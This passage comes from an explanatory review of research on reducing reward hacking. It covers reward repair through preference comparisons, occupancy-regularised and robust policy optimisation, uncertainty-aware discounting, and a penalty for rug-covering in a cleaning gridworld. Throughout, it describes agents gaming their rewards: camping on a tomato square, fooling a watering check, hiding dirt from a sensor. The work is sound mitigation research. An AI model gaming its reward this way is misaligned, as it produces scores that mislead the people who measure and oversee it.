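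A second penalty discourages changes to episodes that the original reward already ranked correctly. Both penalties suit a reward that is too generous to some bad behaviour, which is the usual pattern in reward hacking. They weaken as answers accumulate, so the method can eventually fix other errors. Without the two penalties, performance was lower and less stable in all four test environments.

These environments were the tomato gridworld and the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators. The glucose task used cost as the training reward and health risk as the task metric, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' experiment. After two rounds, the repaired reward led to much better policies than any alternative, except on the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. With nine seeds, the method beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin at some stage in the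 other three environments, and no alternative significantly beat it once the comparisons had begun.

The alternatives failed on the tomato task. One learned a reward from scratch, using many comparisons in which the better episode visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was high whenever the agent was on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one tomato. Another method also corrected the original reward, but compared only episodes from its own policy. All of those episodes headed for the square that makes every tomato look watered, so the comparisons showed only that watering a few tomatoes on the way was better than watering none. Comparing the policy with a reference policy added the missing contrast between episodes that headed for that square and episodes that didn't. The reference policy did not have to be good, and one with random weights worked about as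 well.

This method changes the reward itself, so it can remove a fault, but only one that the policy has already exploited, because the comparisons are drawn from the policy's episodes. The method needs several rounds because PPO may find another exploit when it trains on the corrected reward. The later decline on the glucose task suggests that the repaired reward still contained some error when the rounds ended.

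The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people answer without error and judge episodes by how far their actions fall short of the best ones. The result rules out reward hacking only between those two policies, which is much weaker than showing that the reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

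The program, not people, answered the comparisons, using the true reward with some random errors. Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for COVID. At 30 seconds each, a round of COVID comparisons would take a person about 52 hours. Doubling the noise in the answers worsened the results on the tomato task. Real judges can also all miss the same exploit, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The correction may then reward the exploit further.

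### Staying close to a reference policy

Another option is to keep the faulty reward and penalise the policy for behaving too differently from a reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed such a method in 2024, called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes it, ORPO maximises

$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

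Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and μ is the share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Suppose a reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time on the tomato gridworld's bucket square. If we count only the time on and off that square, the square-root term is about 0.9 for a policy that spends 10 per cent of its time there and about 9.9 for one that stays there all the time. If the reference policy never goes there, any visit by the other policy makes the penalty infinite.

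PPO's clip and KL limits restrict each update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. Comparing how much time the old and new policies spend in each state can detect changes that comparing their action probabilities would understate. For example, a policy that changes its action in only one state may spend the rest of the episode in new states.

The method assumes that the training reward and the true reward have a known correlation r over the situations that the reference policy visits. Outside those situations, the two rewards may disagree completely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when training on such a reward produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. This definition counts fewer harmless cases as hacking than Skalse and colleagues' does, but it depends on the choice of reference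 policy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further by considering every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the training reward. The policy maximises its return under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives a lower limit on how much the policy improves on the reference:

$$r\,J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}}) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})^2}$$

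The formula scales the training reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and measures improvement in the true reward in units of that reward's standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.5 and a policy raises the training reward by 0.5, a chi-squared divergence of 0.3 guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.06. With a divergence of 1, the true reward could fall by 0.5.

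The robust version applies a much larger penalty than ORPO when the correlation is weak. Relative to the training reward, its penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, compared with √(1 − r²) for ORPO. At a correlation of 0.9 these weights are 0.48 and 0.44, but at 0.1 they are 9.9 and 1.0. In five environments, the robust policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, as expected, since they were trained to maximise worst-case return. They also had higher average returns and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

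When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method also shows which weights would most reduce the policy's performance. A designer could use this to decide which part of the reward to check first.

Neither version removes the fault, because the exploit still scores well under the training reward. It may return if someone weakens or removes the penalty. The guarantee also holds only if the assumed correlation is right, which the designer cannot check without some access to the true reward. If the designer instead tries several penalty weights and keeps the one that scores best on the task metric, any flaw in the metric affects the choice.

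If the reference policy is poor, a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit also keeps the new policy close to the reference's mediocre behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors gave the penalty approach an advantage by using the true reward to choose the penalty's type and strength, but their repaired reward still produced better policies.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) suggests reducing the reward where it seems unreliable, rather than where the reference policy rarely goes. The method trains several value networks and collects several ratings of each action, then gives less weight to the reward when the networks or the ratings disagree. Singha reports that this reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in tests with simulated annotators. The method assumes that errors in the reward come with disagreement,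 so if all the annotators make the same mistake, the faulty reward keeps its full weight.

### Penalising a known exploit

If a designer knows exactly how an agent cheats, a direct penalty may be enough. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A cleaning robot can carry the patches to the bin one at a time or cover them with a rug. The training reward comes from a sensor that counts a covered cell as clean, while the task metric counts deliveries to the bin.

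Osei trained the agent with DQN, not PPO. With the sensor reward and a potential-based shaping reward, the trained robot covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward for each patch the robot covered, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The robot trained with this revised reward covered no patches and delivered two. Its final sensor reading was 23, the same as before, so the improvement could not have been detected from the sensor reading alone.

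Each patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered. If the cost is the number of patches in the last two groups, then

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

The penalised total is the sensor gain minus twice the cost, which equals deliveries minus cost. The agent never receives the task metric directly, but the penalty effectively puts it back into the reward. This removes the fault because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor and could detect each one.

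Discounting weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt. With gamma at 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes at least 14 steps after the robot picks up the dirt counts for less than the immediate gain of 1, so picking up a patch and keeping it can still score higher than leaving it on the floor. The paper says that the final policy abandoned no dirt. But its totals show a sensor gain of 3, two deliveries, no covered patches and a cost of 1, so the robot must have ended the episode carrying a patch.

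The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's. Training one agent with the demonstrations but no penalty, and another with the penalty but no demonstrations, would separate the two effects. The final comparison also used a single layout.

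Osei also suggests replacing the penalty with a strict limit, for instance by blocking the cover action or ending the episode once the cost reaches a set number. The identity then guarantees that deliveries fall short of the sensor gain by at most that number. Osei has not yet tested this version.

Both versions protect only against the exploits on the designer's list. Singha points out that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still hack the reward. If the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor does not reach, the sensor reading would rise while the measured cost stayed at zero.
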